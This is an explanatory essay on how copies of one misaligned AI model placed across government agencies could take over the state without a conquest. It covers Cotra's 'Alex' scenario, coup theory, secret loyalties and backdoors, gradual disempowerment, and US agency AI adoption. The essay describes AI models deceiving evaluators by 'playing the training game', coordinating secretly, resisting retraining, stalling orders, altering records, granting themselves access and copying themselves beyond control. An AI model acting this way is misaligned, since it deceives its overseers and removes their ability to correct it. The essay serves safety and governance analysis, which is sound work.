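# Misaligned AI in Government Administration: An Insider That Would Not Need to Conquer the State

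## What is the argument that a misaligned AI in government needs no conquest?

Public administrations use AI systems to sort applications, search records, draft letters and prepare decisions that officials once prepared themselves. Such a system might have aims that nobody intended. If many agencies run copies of it, the flaw in its aims is present in all of them from the first working day. The system would then gain little by overpowering the state from outside, as a hostile AI does in the more familiar version of this worry.

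In a hypothetical country, four agencies have each bought an AI tool. The benefits office's tool drafts decisions on disability claims, and the procurement office's screens bids before a committee sees them. An intelligence agency's tool condenses each night's reporting into a short brief for ministers. The interior ministry's tool runs the national identity register, issuing credentials and suspending those that look fraudulent. All four tools are the same model, though the agencies signed separate contracts, gave the tools different names, and would tell an auditor that they have four systems.

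A *model* here means a trained AI system. Its *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training fixes, distinguish it from other models. An operator can load the same weights thousands of times at once, and each running use is an *instance*, or copy. An instance's *context* is the information available to it while it works, which includes its instructions, the documents in the case, and the conversation so far. The copy in the benefits office has a claimant's medical file in its context, but not the intelligence reports. The four tools therefore share only their weights unless someone connects them.

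*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as *misaligned* when its goals, and with them its behaviour, depart from what its developer or deployer intended. A "goal" here means a steady tendency in what the model does, and the word implies nothing about an inner life. Misalignment is *coherent* if the model pursues the same unintended aim in nearly every context, and *context-dependent* if the unintended behaviour appears only under certain prompts, tasks or triggers.

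The word *insider* comes from security practice. The US *National Insider Threat Policy* of November 2012 defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, including its information, networks and systems. The threat is that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the country's security, and even a decline in a department's capabilities counts as harm. The policy is still in force, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) requires agencies with access to classified information to meet the 26 minimum standards issued with it.

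The official vocabulary of insider threats does not easily fit a model with posts in four agencies. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes negligent, accidental and malicious insiders, and treats collusion as a kind of malice in which insiders work with an outside attacker. Copies of a model that share a goal need no attacker to recruit them. The official definitions also refer to a *person*, although Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models already have an insider's access and can do the same harm. CISA added a section on AI when it revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the section deals with staff who tamper with models and outsiders who use deepfakes. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out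 that the guide omits the risk that AI systems themselves create. In what follows, an insider can be a person or an AI system, and a *post* is any position in an administration with its own access and authority, whichever of the two holds it.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. One model holds posts with real authority across the state.
2. The copies share the model's misalignment.
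3. What the copies do adds up, either because they coordinate or because a common disposition pushes every post in the same direction.
4. Separate contexts and separate permissions do not prevent this.
5. Oversight does not detect the misalignment and remove it in time.

If all five hold, the model already has its hands on what a coup would be for, and nothing is left to conquer.

The words "real authority" matter in the first premise because a copy that only corrects a ministry's spelling is not a serious concern. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars might tempt armed forces to deploy AI too freely, says a misaligned system would be more dangerous if it were given information, the power to issue commands, or freedom to act without human approval. These are hypotheses about military systems, but they also help distinguish the civilian posts. The intelligence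 copy has information, while the identity copy has power, since a person whose credential it suspends may be unable to draw a pension. How much freedom any of the four copies has depends on whether the official who signs the file still reads it.

The second premise is easy to overstate, because AI systems with identical weights can still behave differently. In 2020, Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced AI systems of a given period will probably be aligned or misaligned together, but this is a forecast that evidence could support or weaken.

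The conclusion needs all five premises, so doubts about them compound. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The premises are probably not independent, though. A model able to coordinate across agencies that nobody had connected would likely also be good at escaping its monitors, so premises 4 and 5 tend to be both true or both false, which raises the joint probability.

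### Acting together, or merely alike

In the *coordinated version* of the argument, the copies pursue a shared aim together. Suppose the procurement copy favours one supplier of computing power, and an auditor starts to ask why. The identity copy suspends the auditor's credential for suspected fraud, and the intelligence copy leaves the matter out of the morning brief. Each copy acts within the normal powers of its post, but together they protect the favoured supplier's position, which no single copy could do alone.

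In the *uncoordinated version*, each copy acts without considering the others. Suppose training has left the model with a slight bias towards outcomes that make people rely on it more. The benefits copy writes reasons that officials find hard to check without its help. The procurement copy scores a bid slightly higher if the product ties in with AI tools, and the copy that briefs ministers says little about reports of failed automated systems. After some years, these small biases have moved the state a long way in a direction that no minister or voter chose.

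Both versions need the model to hold real posts, but they make very different demands on premise 2. The coordinated version requires coherent misalignment. The copies must have the same aim at every post, and that aim must extend beyond the case each copy is handling, or they would have nothing to cooperate about. The uncoordinated version requires only a shared bias, which can even depend on context, provided that its trigger occurs at many posts.

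The coordinated version of the argument is weakest at premise 4, because the copies could not coordinate if barriers kept them from signalling to or predicting one another. Those barriers would not help if the copies did not need to coordinate. In that case, only tight limits on what the AI in each post may do, or instructions strong enough to override its tendency, would help.

Oversight may also be harder if the copies share a bias without coordinating, because they may have nothing to hide. An auditor could read many files and find each decision defensible, since the bias shows only when the decisions are examined together. Copies that coordinate, by contrast, have to hide it, and catching one gives officials a reason to withdraw them all.

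The conclusion that there is "nothing left to conquer" also means something different in each version. In the coordinated version, AI ends up in control of the state, whereas in the uncoordinated version ministers lose control and nobody else gains it. The phrase then means that defenders never get a moment of seizure to resist.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had drawn a similar distinction in *What failure looks like* (2019). Half of the essay describes systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as law enforcement that reduces complaints by suppressing them. The other half describes systems that seek influence, behave well as long as it benefits them, and stop behaving well once a war or a cyberattack has left society unable to recover from their failure. Those systems could match one another's choices without communicating, because each can recognise the same opportunity.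 That would be *tacit coordination*, which belongs with the coordinated version.

Opponents can accept that the agencies have bought the same model, with the same weights, and still deny that the copies form a single actor that could hold power. The four copies have no common memory, do different work under different instructions, and answer to different supervisors. A country may train all its senior officials at one college and give them the same drafting habits and blind spots, but nobody concludes that the treasury and the prison service are conspiring. Officials' behaviour depends heavily on their post, and the same may be true of a model, whose instructions and case files could shape an instance's output far more than a faint tendency left over from training. Agencies can make their copies differ more by training them further for their own field, or set one copy to look for faults in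 another's work. On this view, any shared bias that remains resembles the faults that bad guidance and bad software already cause in administrations, which appeals, audits and courts exist to correct.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development, counts all the copies of an AI as one mind, contrary to the college comparison. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that if one to five companies run a million copies of each of their one to three smartest AIs, roughly ten minds get to decide almost everything. Much of the disagreement is empirical and depends on how far the weights, rather than the context, determine what a copy does when something is at stake.

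### The story of Alex

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an early and detailed scenario in which many copies of one model are put to work. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a single model, Alex, to do whatever a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate what people do at a keyboard. It then practises a wide range of tasks, from mathematics puzzles to business advice, and receives rewards based largely on human judgement.

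Training pushes Alex towards whatever earns reward, and because human judges make mistakes, a false or flattering answer sometimes earns more than an honest one. Cotra's example is an Alex that the Catholic Church trains in the 1400s and rewards for a false account of the solar system. A model that understands its situation can recognise such cases, so training favours a policy that Cotra calls "playing the training game", in which the model always looks safe and helpful but departs from what people want wherever that earns more reward. Magma's safety work does not remove this incentive. Its engineers penalise the bad behaviour they find and repeat the process until Alex passes every test they can devise, but a model playing the training game would also pass those tests.

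Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies work much faster than people, and their results lead to more and better copies. Soon the engineers can't follow events well enough to judge single decisions, so they reward Alex for coarse signs of success, such as rising profits. Cotra argues that Alex would then gain more by taking control of the rewards than by earning them. Copies with other motives would also have reason to take control, since most aims are easier to achieve if humans can no longer retrain them. If Magma caught and penalised a premature attempt, Alex would probably become more patient. The scenario ends in an "uprising or coup".

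Cotra makes three assumptions: that companies race ahead, that this kind of training scales up to models that can advance science on their own, and that companies take only the obvious precautions. Cotra does not assert the first or third, but uses them to show what would follow. Cotra also calls the scenario very unlikely in its exact form, and expected slower progress, with more division of labour between different models. The argument is conditional, and it assumes a good deal on the point most relevant to government by treating the deployed copies as one "Alex civilization" with common interests. In a footnote, Cotra raises the possibility of giving copies an incentive to expose each other's lies, and warns that such schemes would need significant caution.

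### When the employer is a state

In Cotra's story, Alex works for a company, and its copies begin with technical skill but no authority over anyone. To gain control, they must first get ahead of human science, and then seize the datacentre by force, coerce the people who enter the rewards, or fake everything those people see. Copies working for a government would have less to conquer. A copy that decides a disability claim does so with the state's authority, and the office that pays out acts on the decision whether a person or a machine wrote it. The model would need no new weapons, and perhaps no abilities beyond those of a competent official.

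The state is also the body that would normally intervene against a misaligned AI. If Magma lost control of Alex, a government could cut the power, freeze the accounts and send the police. Those measures are much less certain to work when the payments, police rosters and identity checks all run on Alex. Human plotters could exploit the same dependence. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* warns that leaders with loyal AI staff would no longer need human supporters.

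In other respects, the argument is harder to make for a state. Magma's copies share a datacentre and a research programme, and Magma keeps retraining Alex on what they do, so lessons from one copy's work can reach the rest. Government copies are separated by barriers that exist for other reasons, such as secrecy rules, data protection law and rivalry between ministries. If an agency runs a fixed version of a model, its copies' experience also isn't pooled until the next version arrives. Premise 4 therefore needs a better defence for a state than it needed for Magma.

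Those walls also divide the supervisors. Magma's engineers at least know that they are dealing with one model. In the invented country, each agency watches only its own tool. Only the supplier can change the weights, and it may see little of the work. Nobody has the job of comparing the benefits decisions with the ministers' brief. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra described a choice for AI companies that rely on AI for their own safety work, and a ministry would face it too. They can check everything, which makes checking the bottleneck, or they can stop checking without good grounds for trust, which gives the AIs the power to take over.

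Christiano had already applied this idea to government in 2019. He argued that as police forces, bureaucracies and armies automate, leaders may one day find that they still hold office but no longer control these institutions. A commander might give an order and nothing would happen. The leaders would panic and respond, but their response would depend on the same automated systems, and by then "the game may be up". Christiano called such events "bloodless revolutions" and added that influence-seeking systems might bring them about by legal means.

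## Why does seizing a state usually take conquest, and what would AI staff change?

A state works because many thousands of people do their jobs. Anyone who wants to seize it from outside has to get into the offices where decisions take effect, win over or frighten enough of the officials there, and make everyone else expect the attempt to succeed. "Conquest" here means any such takeover, whether by an army over a campaign or by a group of colonels in a night. A model that already staffs the offices has access from the start. How much of the remaining work it could skip depends on why officials and soldiers obey.

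### Why officers join coups they dislike

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) studies military coups using a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Singh defines an attempt as any open action by part of the army, police or security forces to overthrow the government. An attempt succeeds if it displaces the government for at least a week. According to figures from Singh's data quoted in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016), 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and 50% in Asia had at least one attempt during that period.

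Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said that their political views had little to do with the side they took in a coup. They joined the side they expected to win. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others seem likely to choose. The two sides also avoid a ruinous fight, because they belong to the same country and want to rule it. Singh therefore rejects older accounts that treated a coup either as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

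Loyalty can have little effect in such a game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 10 by ending up on the losing side, whichever side that is, and gains 2 by standing by a government the officer likes. If *p* is the officer's estimate of the coup's chance of success, the expected value is −10(1 − *p*) for joining and −10*p* + 2 for staying loyal. The officer does better to join once *p* exceeds 0.6. If the officer did not care about the government, the threshold would be 0.5.

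The plotters' main task is therefore to raise *p* in every officer's mind at once. Singh calls this "making a fact", as a review in Australian Outlook explains. The plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections, which nobody dares to raise. Davidson argues that a tenth of the army can prevail this way because the others may prefer the government but not know that their colleagues do too.

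The same mechanism can defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded both the country and the plotters that the coup's troops were deserting. The plotters called off the attack on parliament, and the coup collapsed.

Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts Singh's theory in outline but doubts that it is complete. Singh's sample starts in 1950, and seven of the eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Germany in July 1944, officers stopped believing the plotters' claim that the whole army was with them once they learned that Hitler was alive. In Japan in February 1936, the emperor's order to suppress a rising decided the outcome because even the rebels considered his authority divine. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels took a major television station, which should have helped them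 according to the theory, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. What people find credible evidently depends on whom they regard as the rightful ruler and on how many other sources of information they have. Both factors matter for an AI that would work by shaping what officials believe.

Foreign conquerors also depend on officials, and they have often found a centralised state easier to run once they had taken it. When the Manchus took Beijing in 1644, they kept the Ming dynasty's ministries and its examinations for officials, and in Peru the Spanish adapted the Inca labour draft to supply their silver mines. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no capital to capture and no ruler whose surrender would bind the rest, and they stayed independent of Spain for more than two centuries. Machiavelli observed in *The Prince* that a kingdom whose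 servants all depend on one ruler is hard to enter, because nobody inside will help the invader, but easy to hold afterwards. Administrative AI would already be inside the state, so it would not face the difficulty of getting in. The analogy is loose, however. Spain's conquests in the Americas also owed much to epidemics, civil war and local allies, and Ming loyalists fought on for decades. The officials these conquerors inherited were also people, who could bargain, defect or stall.

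### Staff who cannot refuse

In their April 2025 Forethought report on coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from rulers' dependence on other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse, and their reluctance to follow unlawful orders has been an important check on power. If AI loyal to the ruler did their jobs, strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the ruler could eventually do without even the allies who had helped in the coup.

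The report describes three routes to seizing power. Leaders might openly demand AI staff that put their orders first, someone might build a hidden loyalty into a model, or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves. In its example of the first route, a popular president announces AI systems for the whole executive branch that will prioritise presidential directives and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let the plan proceed, and no soldier has to act. Governments also leave many of their legal powers unused for lack of staff, so cheap AI labour may increase the president's power without any change in the law. It would let a leader use those powers fully, and selectively against opponents.

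AI staff would change Singh's game because an AI instance, unlike an officer, has no career or family to protect and no prison sentence to fear. Its behavior in a crisis follows from its training and instructions, so whoever shaped those has decided in advance how it will respond, whereas plotters normally have to get officers to go along in a single night. The plotters would not need every system on their side. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that 10% could be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers, because doing nothing when authority is in dispute looks like a cautious rule for any single system but could help plotters if most systems followed it.

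Replacing officials with AI could also strengthen the check that comes from staff refusing unlawful orders. People sometimes obey such orders out of fear, and a model that reliably refused them would be harder to intimidate. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law, but warns that authorities disagree about what the law is during a constitutional crisis.

In these scenarios, humans seize power using AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025. The report leaves open whether that AI is aligned. If it only seemed loyal, according to the report, a coup might succeed for a time, until the AI took power for itself. Officials who can refuse to cooperate are a check on any aim that depends on the administration. Once AI replaces them, its aims matter far more, whether a ruler chose those aims or training produced them by mistake.

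### A state that no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without any plot to take it from them. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but the paper argues that it may matter more that states cannot function without them. Governments need workers whose incomes they can tax, and soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. They also need officials and judges, who use discretion in applying the law, and they need most of the public to comply without being forced.

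AI could weaken each of these ties. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, the treasury would depend more on their profits and less on a skilled and healthy population. One comparison is with *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar revenue and can ignore their citizens. Automated surveillance and weapons would make the security forces stronger while removing the people in them who might refuse orders. AI that drafted and interpreted the law could make it too complex for anyone to use without AI. Governments would still adopt these systems because rival states were doing so, because the systems were cheaper, and because an AI official does not build its own power base if the government successfully controls it.

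At the milder end of this process, people still vote and politicians still sign laws, but they rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, and to draft and implement them. No system needs to seek power, and each may be following its own instructions. The scenario therefore requires less than the uncoordinated version of the insider argument, which needs at least a shared bias. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, also takes such slow routes seriously and discussed them alongside deliberate seizures in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025.

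One of the paper's authors later said that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it raises the risk of an AI takeover, a link the paper does not develop. The author compared the effect to that of race dynamics and added that the coauthors might not agree. In government, the link is that an administration that has let its human staff go has fewer people who would notice a misaligned model or could refuse to act on its output, and nobody to take back the work if ministers switched the model off.

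*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of several critiques of the paper's conclusion, argues that if AI is aligned, the people with formal power over the state will keep it. The few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading and agree to stop. Ordinary citizens might lose their influence, but power would be concentrated in human hands. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity could lose control to well-behaved systems, but it is less reassuring about a misaligned insider because it holds only "absent misalignment".

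Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue more generally that delegation does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, other options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause would give governments time to rebuild their own capacity, but it would not by itself remove a misaligned model from posts it already held.

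### The powers that come with a post

The four AI tools in the invented country already have several of the powers that plotters risk their lives to get. Of these, power over information comes most completely with the job. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that when a staffer asks a model for policy options, the model has to list one first, and when a legislator asks what the evidence shows, it has to select which evidence to present. Commercial models already do this kind of background research and drafting for officials in the United States. In the invented country, the copy that writes the ministers' brief chooses each night what to leave out.

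Forethought describes how this power could replace the radio station. In one scenario, most of an army's staff use the same AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. A group of officers hacks it and has it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A misaligned adviser could send the same message without being hacked, which would come close to taking power with no conquest at all. The failed coup in Turkey in 2016 shows the limit of this method, because ministers and officers also have phones, newspapers and colleagues.

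An administrative AI could also carry out orders selectively. The copy that handles benefits could process one policy promptly and delay another by requesting more documents, as reluctant human officials have long done. This could keep a minister's reform from reaching the public, but it would not let the AI pass a reform of its own, and the backlog would show up in statistics that somebody may read. Such delays are more dangerous in a crisis, when a few days of inaction may give another party all the time it needs.

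Where an agency lets the AI decide, a claimant can lose a benefit or a company can lose a contract at once, and they have to challenge the decision to get it back. The AI would have this power without seizing the state, but the power is narrow. Each decision applies to one case and a court can reverse it, so the AI could in effect set policy only by biasing many thousands of decisions in the same direction.

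Records last longer than decisions, so if the AI copy that handles identity records alters an entry, later officials will treat the entry as fact, and so will an auditor who uses the same register. The alteration lasts only if nobody keeps an independent version, because an old backup or a citizen's paper certificate can be used to reverse it.

Unlike the other powers, the power to grant access can be used to gain more power. An AI that issues credentials could create accounts or widen the permissions of existing ones. How much access it could gain depends on the barriers between agencies and on whether a human approves each grant. If those barriers are weak, a model could use this post more easily than any other to gain the powers its other posts lack.

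### What the model would still lack

None of the four posts commands armed personnel. By Singh's definition, a coup needs part of the army, police or security forces, so an administrative AI could not stage one by itself. The claim that it would not need conquest fails here unless the armed forces have also handed the model their weapons or command systems. Otherwise, the AI would have to work through commanders who believe what it tells them. This could work, because armies act on intelligence and on orders that somebody drafts, but the commanders would still make the decision, and they may check, hesitate or refuse.

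Under the law, the benefits office and the minister have authority, but the model has none of its own. A decision drafted by AI binds a claimant because an official or a statute has given it authority, and whoever gave that authority can withdraw it. On AXRP, Davidson pointed out that if a government fully automated a body with formal powers, opponents could bring in their own AI to analyse and advise, but it would have no legal authority to act. Until its authority was withdrawn, a model in office would therefore have an advantage over an equally capable model outside. It would not need people to accept it as a ruler as long as they continued to recognise the office.

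The model's hold on hardware is weaker still. The computers belong to the state or to a supplier, and the supplier can change the weights or stop serving the model. A model that loses its servers loses every post at once, whereas a dismissed general keeps his friends and his knowledge of the army. To be secure, the model would have to copy itself to machines that others do not control, which is a break-in and therefore a small conquest. Otherwise its safety would rest on the state's dependence on it. That dependence makes ministers reluctant to remove the model but does not give it control over them, and a government that has kept trained staff and a fallback system can manage without it.

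Courts and voters would also have to cooperate. Even basic tasks such as collecting taxes depend on willing compliance, as Kulveit and colleagues stress. The public would not have to knowingly obey an AI, since people who comply with a letter from the tax office seldom ask who wrote it. An election can remove the ministers and leave the same AI working for their successors. But people are obeying the office, and they might stop if they learned that it was serving hidden ends. Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because too much of society would not cooperate.

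The model could therefore enter the state without conquest, but staying there without it would be harder. It could use information, delay, decisions, records and access from the first day, but only while the people who command soldiers, hold legal authority or can switch it off saw no reason to intervene. Coup plotters face their greatest danger on the night of the coup, whereas the misaligned insider would face a smaller danger every day. To end that danger for good, it would probably have to take something by force, fraud or theft.

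### An insider with a master

A model in the same posts might instead be working for a person. *AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes three ways an attacker could turn a model to their own purposes. The attacker could give it a general political bias, which ordinary tests should reveal. They could add a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears. Or they could give it a *secret loyalty*, which leads it to advance their interests across many situations without any trigger. Political bias and secret loyalty resemble coherent misalignment, and a backdoor resembles context-dependent misalignment, except that someone intended the result. The ministry that bought the model did not intend it, so from the ministry's perspective the model is misaligned whether its aim was planted or accidental.

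IAPS judged that current models lacked the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme on anyone's behalf, but might acquire them soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that simple secret loyalties are already possible in models whose weights are public, and that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss them. It also cites a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can give one person's opinions special weight, though it does not prove that anyone planted a loyalty.

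Both kinds of insider have a hidden aim and authorised access at many posts, and every power in the list above is available to both. They differ because a human master, whom the ICML paper calls the *principal*, may already have what the AI lacks. A head of state has legal recognition and formal command of the army. An AI company has the weights and often the hardware. A foreign government has its own army, though no standing with the country's courts or voters. An AI that serves a president would thus come closest to taking a state without conquest, by completing the president's control. A model that serves its own ends has no principal, so it would have to deceive or replace someone in such a position. A principal can also tell all the copies when to act, whereas copies with an accidental aim would have to work that out for themselves.

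An AI insider is easier to look for if it secretly serves a person or organisation. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that auditors then have a well-defined target, because they can check whether the model treats one particular person or organisation differently from comparable ones. They could change the name in a file and see whether the advice changes. That test doesn't work for an aim that arose by accident, because there is no name to change. Planting a loyalty also leaves evidence, such as training data, staff who know, and stored weights in which a better test might reveal the loyalty years later.

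The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch has strong reason to test a model for loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but much less reason to test it for loyalty to the executive itself. The agencies able to run such tests all belong to that branch, so the foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside it. No one has a similar reason to overlook an aim the model acquired by accident. Ministers, suppliers and opposition parties would all gain if someone found it, though a supplier might prefer to be told privately.

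Davidson expects it to become feasible to plant secret loyalties in a model before models can scheme by accident. A model that schemes by accident must work out its situation and pass unfamiliar tests on its own, while a company could set a huge number of AI researchers to training a model for exactly those tests. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, hoped that the risk of misalignment might deter plotters, since a company that could build a model with one hidden loyalty ought to worry that the model had another, and would be rash to stake a coup on it. Davidson was not convinced at first, because a company that had already accepted the risk of deploying the model would add little to that risk by making the model loyal. Filan replied that a coup would require spreading the model further and faster than the company otherwise would, and Davidson agreed that fear of misalignment would then make plotters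 hesitate. It would not stop a president who wrongly believed the model was aligned. Davidson said such a president might put the model in charge of an automated army and stage the coup, which would make it easier for the AI to take over itself.

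## How close are governments to putting one model at every post?

Public records can help check much of the first premise, that one model holds posts with real authority across the state. Governments announce their AI contracts, and some publish lists of the systems they run, but the announcements are vague. A department that has "adopted AI" may have given ten thousand people a chatbot, or it may have let a program start refusing claims. Two agencies that both "use ChatGPT" may be running different weights.

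### Degrees of sameness and authority

Agencies can have "the same AI" in four senses. They may share only a *vendor*, which can sell them quite different models. They may share a *model family*, a line of related models with one name, such as Google's Gemini. They share a *version* if their tools run on the same weights, and a *configuration* if the instructions, connected data and permissions also match. The premise requires the same version. In the invented country, the four tools share a version but not a configuration. An agency can also *fine-tune* a model, or train it further on the agency's own material, which changes the weights and produces a new, closely related model.

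Product names don't reliably show which model an agency uses. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so an agency with Copilot and an agency with ChatGPT can have different vendors but the same model family. Other companies sell platforms that run models they did not make. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, one of these companies, complained to the US government that it could not answer for models outside its control. Two ministries could buy different platforms of this kind and end up with the same model, without either having a contract with the model's developer.

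An AI can have three levels of authority. In the benefits office, *assistance* means that the AI summarises the medical file and an official decides the claim. *Recommendation* means that the AI proposes a refusal, which an official approves or changes. *Action without review* means that the AI issues the refusal and a person looks at it only if the claimant appeals. An office can move from the second level to the third with the same software if the official starts approving proposals without reading them.

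### The Pentagon's platform

The US Defense Department has come closer than any other large institution to giving its whole staff one AI. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI to soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force all adopted the platform as their preferred system. Gemini was the first commercial model on it, and the only one for almost nine months. Pistillo and colleagues counted more than 1.3 million users in mid-2026, all of them using that single model family.

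That changed on 31 August 2026, when the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, 3 million people can now use the additions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

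Fewer people use GenAI.mil than are allowed to, though the gap is closing. A senior official said in September that 1.7 million people had logged in, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. About 500,000 of them used it almost every day. At the start of the second Trump administration, only about 80,000 people in the department had used generative AI at all. In the same week as Harper, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that higher figure, also from a top official. The two figures are hard to reconcile, since a single week's users should not outnumber everyone who has ever logged in, but both are more than half the workforce.

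These people mostly use the platform as an assistant. The department's version of ChatGPT is for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and users can build their own assistants for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. All three model families are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers the most sensitive unclassified data. By April 2026 staff had also built 100,000 *agents*, systems that carry out a task in several steps with some independence, and Pistillo and colleagues report that these may work on data at the same level. Many of the agents probably run on the same model version, but each has its own configuration. The number of agents is a poor guide to their authority, because one that books a flight counts the same as one that approves a payment.

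Less is public about the classified networks. Models already run on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, and the department plans to put the most advanced ones on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service account of AI in intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and press reports of systems that identify and rank targets during live operations. Ranking targets amounts to recommending whom to kill. The department has also reportedly supplied data to fine-tune models, which would give the department model weights that no civilian agency uses.

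### Civilian agencies

US civilian agencies buy much of their AI through OneGov, a programme under which the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, negotiates one price for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), and a month later it added Grok for 42 cents (GSA, 2025). By September 2026, according to GSA, the programme's AI agreements had widened access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. Its newest agreement with OpenAI runs for 27 months from October 2026, halves the price of usage and is also open to state, local and tribal governments. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) puts the eligible workforce at about 23 million people, of whom more than a million already had access to ChatGPT.

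A single vendor could therefore reach every level of American government, and new versions arrive quickly. Kelley (2026) notes in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for government work in early August 2026, only weeks after one of them played a part in an autonomous digital attack. The offer OpenAI announced five weeks later already included the next generation, GPT-6 Astra. Agencies that use a model on the vendor's servers do not choose their upgrade dates the way they would with their own software, so they can all receive a new version, along with any new flaw in it, at about the same time.

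Access to AI in government is still well ahead of use. The polling firm Gallup found that 43% of public-sector employees, including state and local staff, used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, but only 21% used it several times a week or more. Use is much higher in some offices. More than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, use language models, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*. But the agency keeps four different AI tools, which hardly fits the premise of one model at every post.

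The fullest public list is the federal inventory of AI uses, which the White House budget office completed in April 2026. It has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% rise in a year, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%. They seem to use different totals for 2024, since GovExec gives 1,757 and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130.

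GovExec also found that Copilot supports 102 of the entries and Anthropic's Claude 25, or about 3% and 1% of the list. An entry can be a chatbot for a whole department or a program for one laboratory, so these shares are a poor guide to how many people use each product. They do suggest a varied list, which includes machine intelligence for small satellites and software that spots odd behaviour on a network. Many such systems are very different from a general-purpose language model. Testing the premise would require a count by model version, which nobody has published.

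*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register based on the official file, lists more AI uses as not yet deployed (1,479) than as deployed (1,040), along with 440 pilots and 314 retired uses. In their opinion piece *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) object that many of the planned uses would hand sensitive functions to AI. The register includes systems in the same kinds of posts as in the invented country, with 56 in benefits processing and 90 in procurement and financial management.

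Agencies must mark an AI use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects, and they marked 445. Under the previous administration, the test was broader and also covered AI that "significantly influence[d]" an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their marking between the two inventories, including a system that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. A system that makes recommendations can therefore drop out of the high-impact count while keeping its influence. The same may happen with AI used in hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes guidance that AI that helps evaluate applicants probably needs no extra scrutiny.

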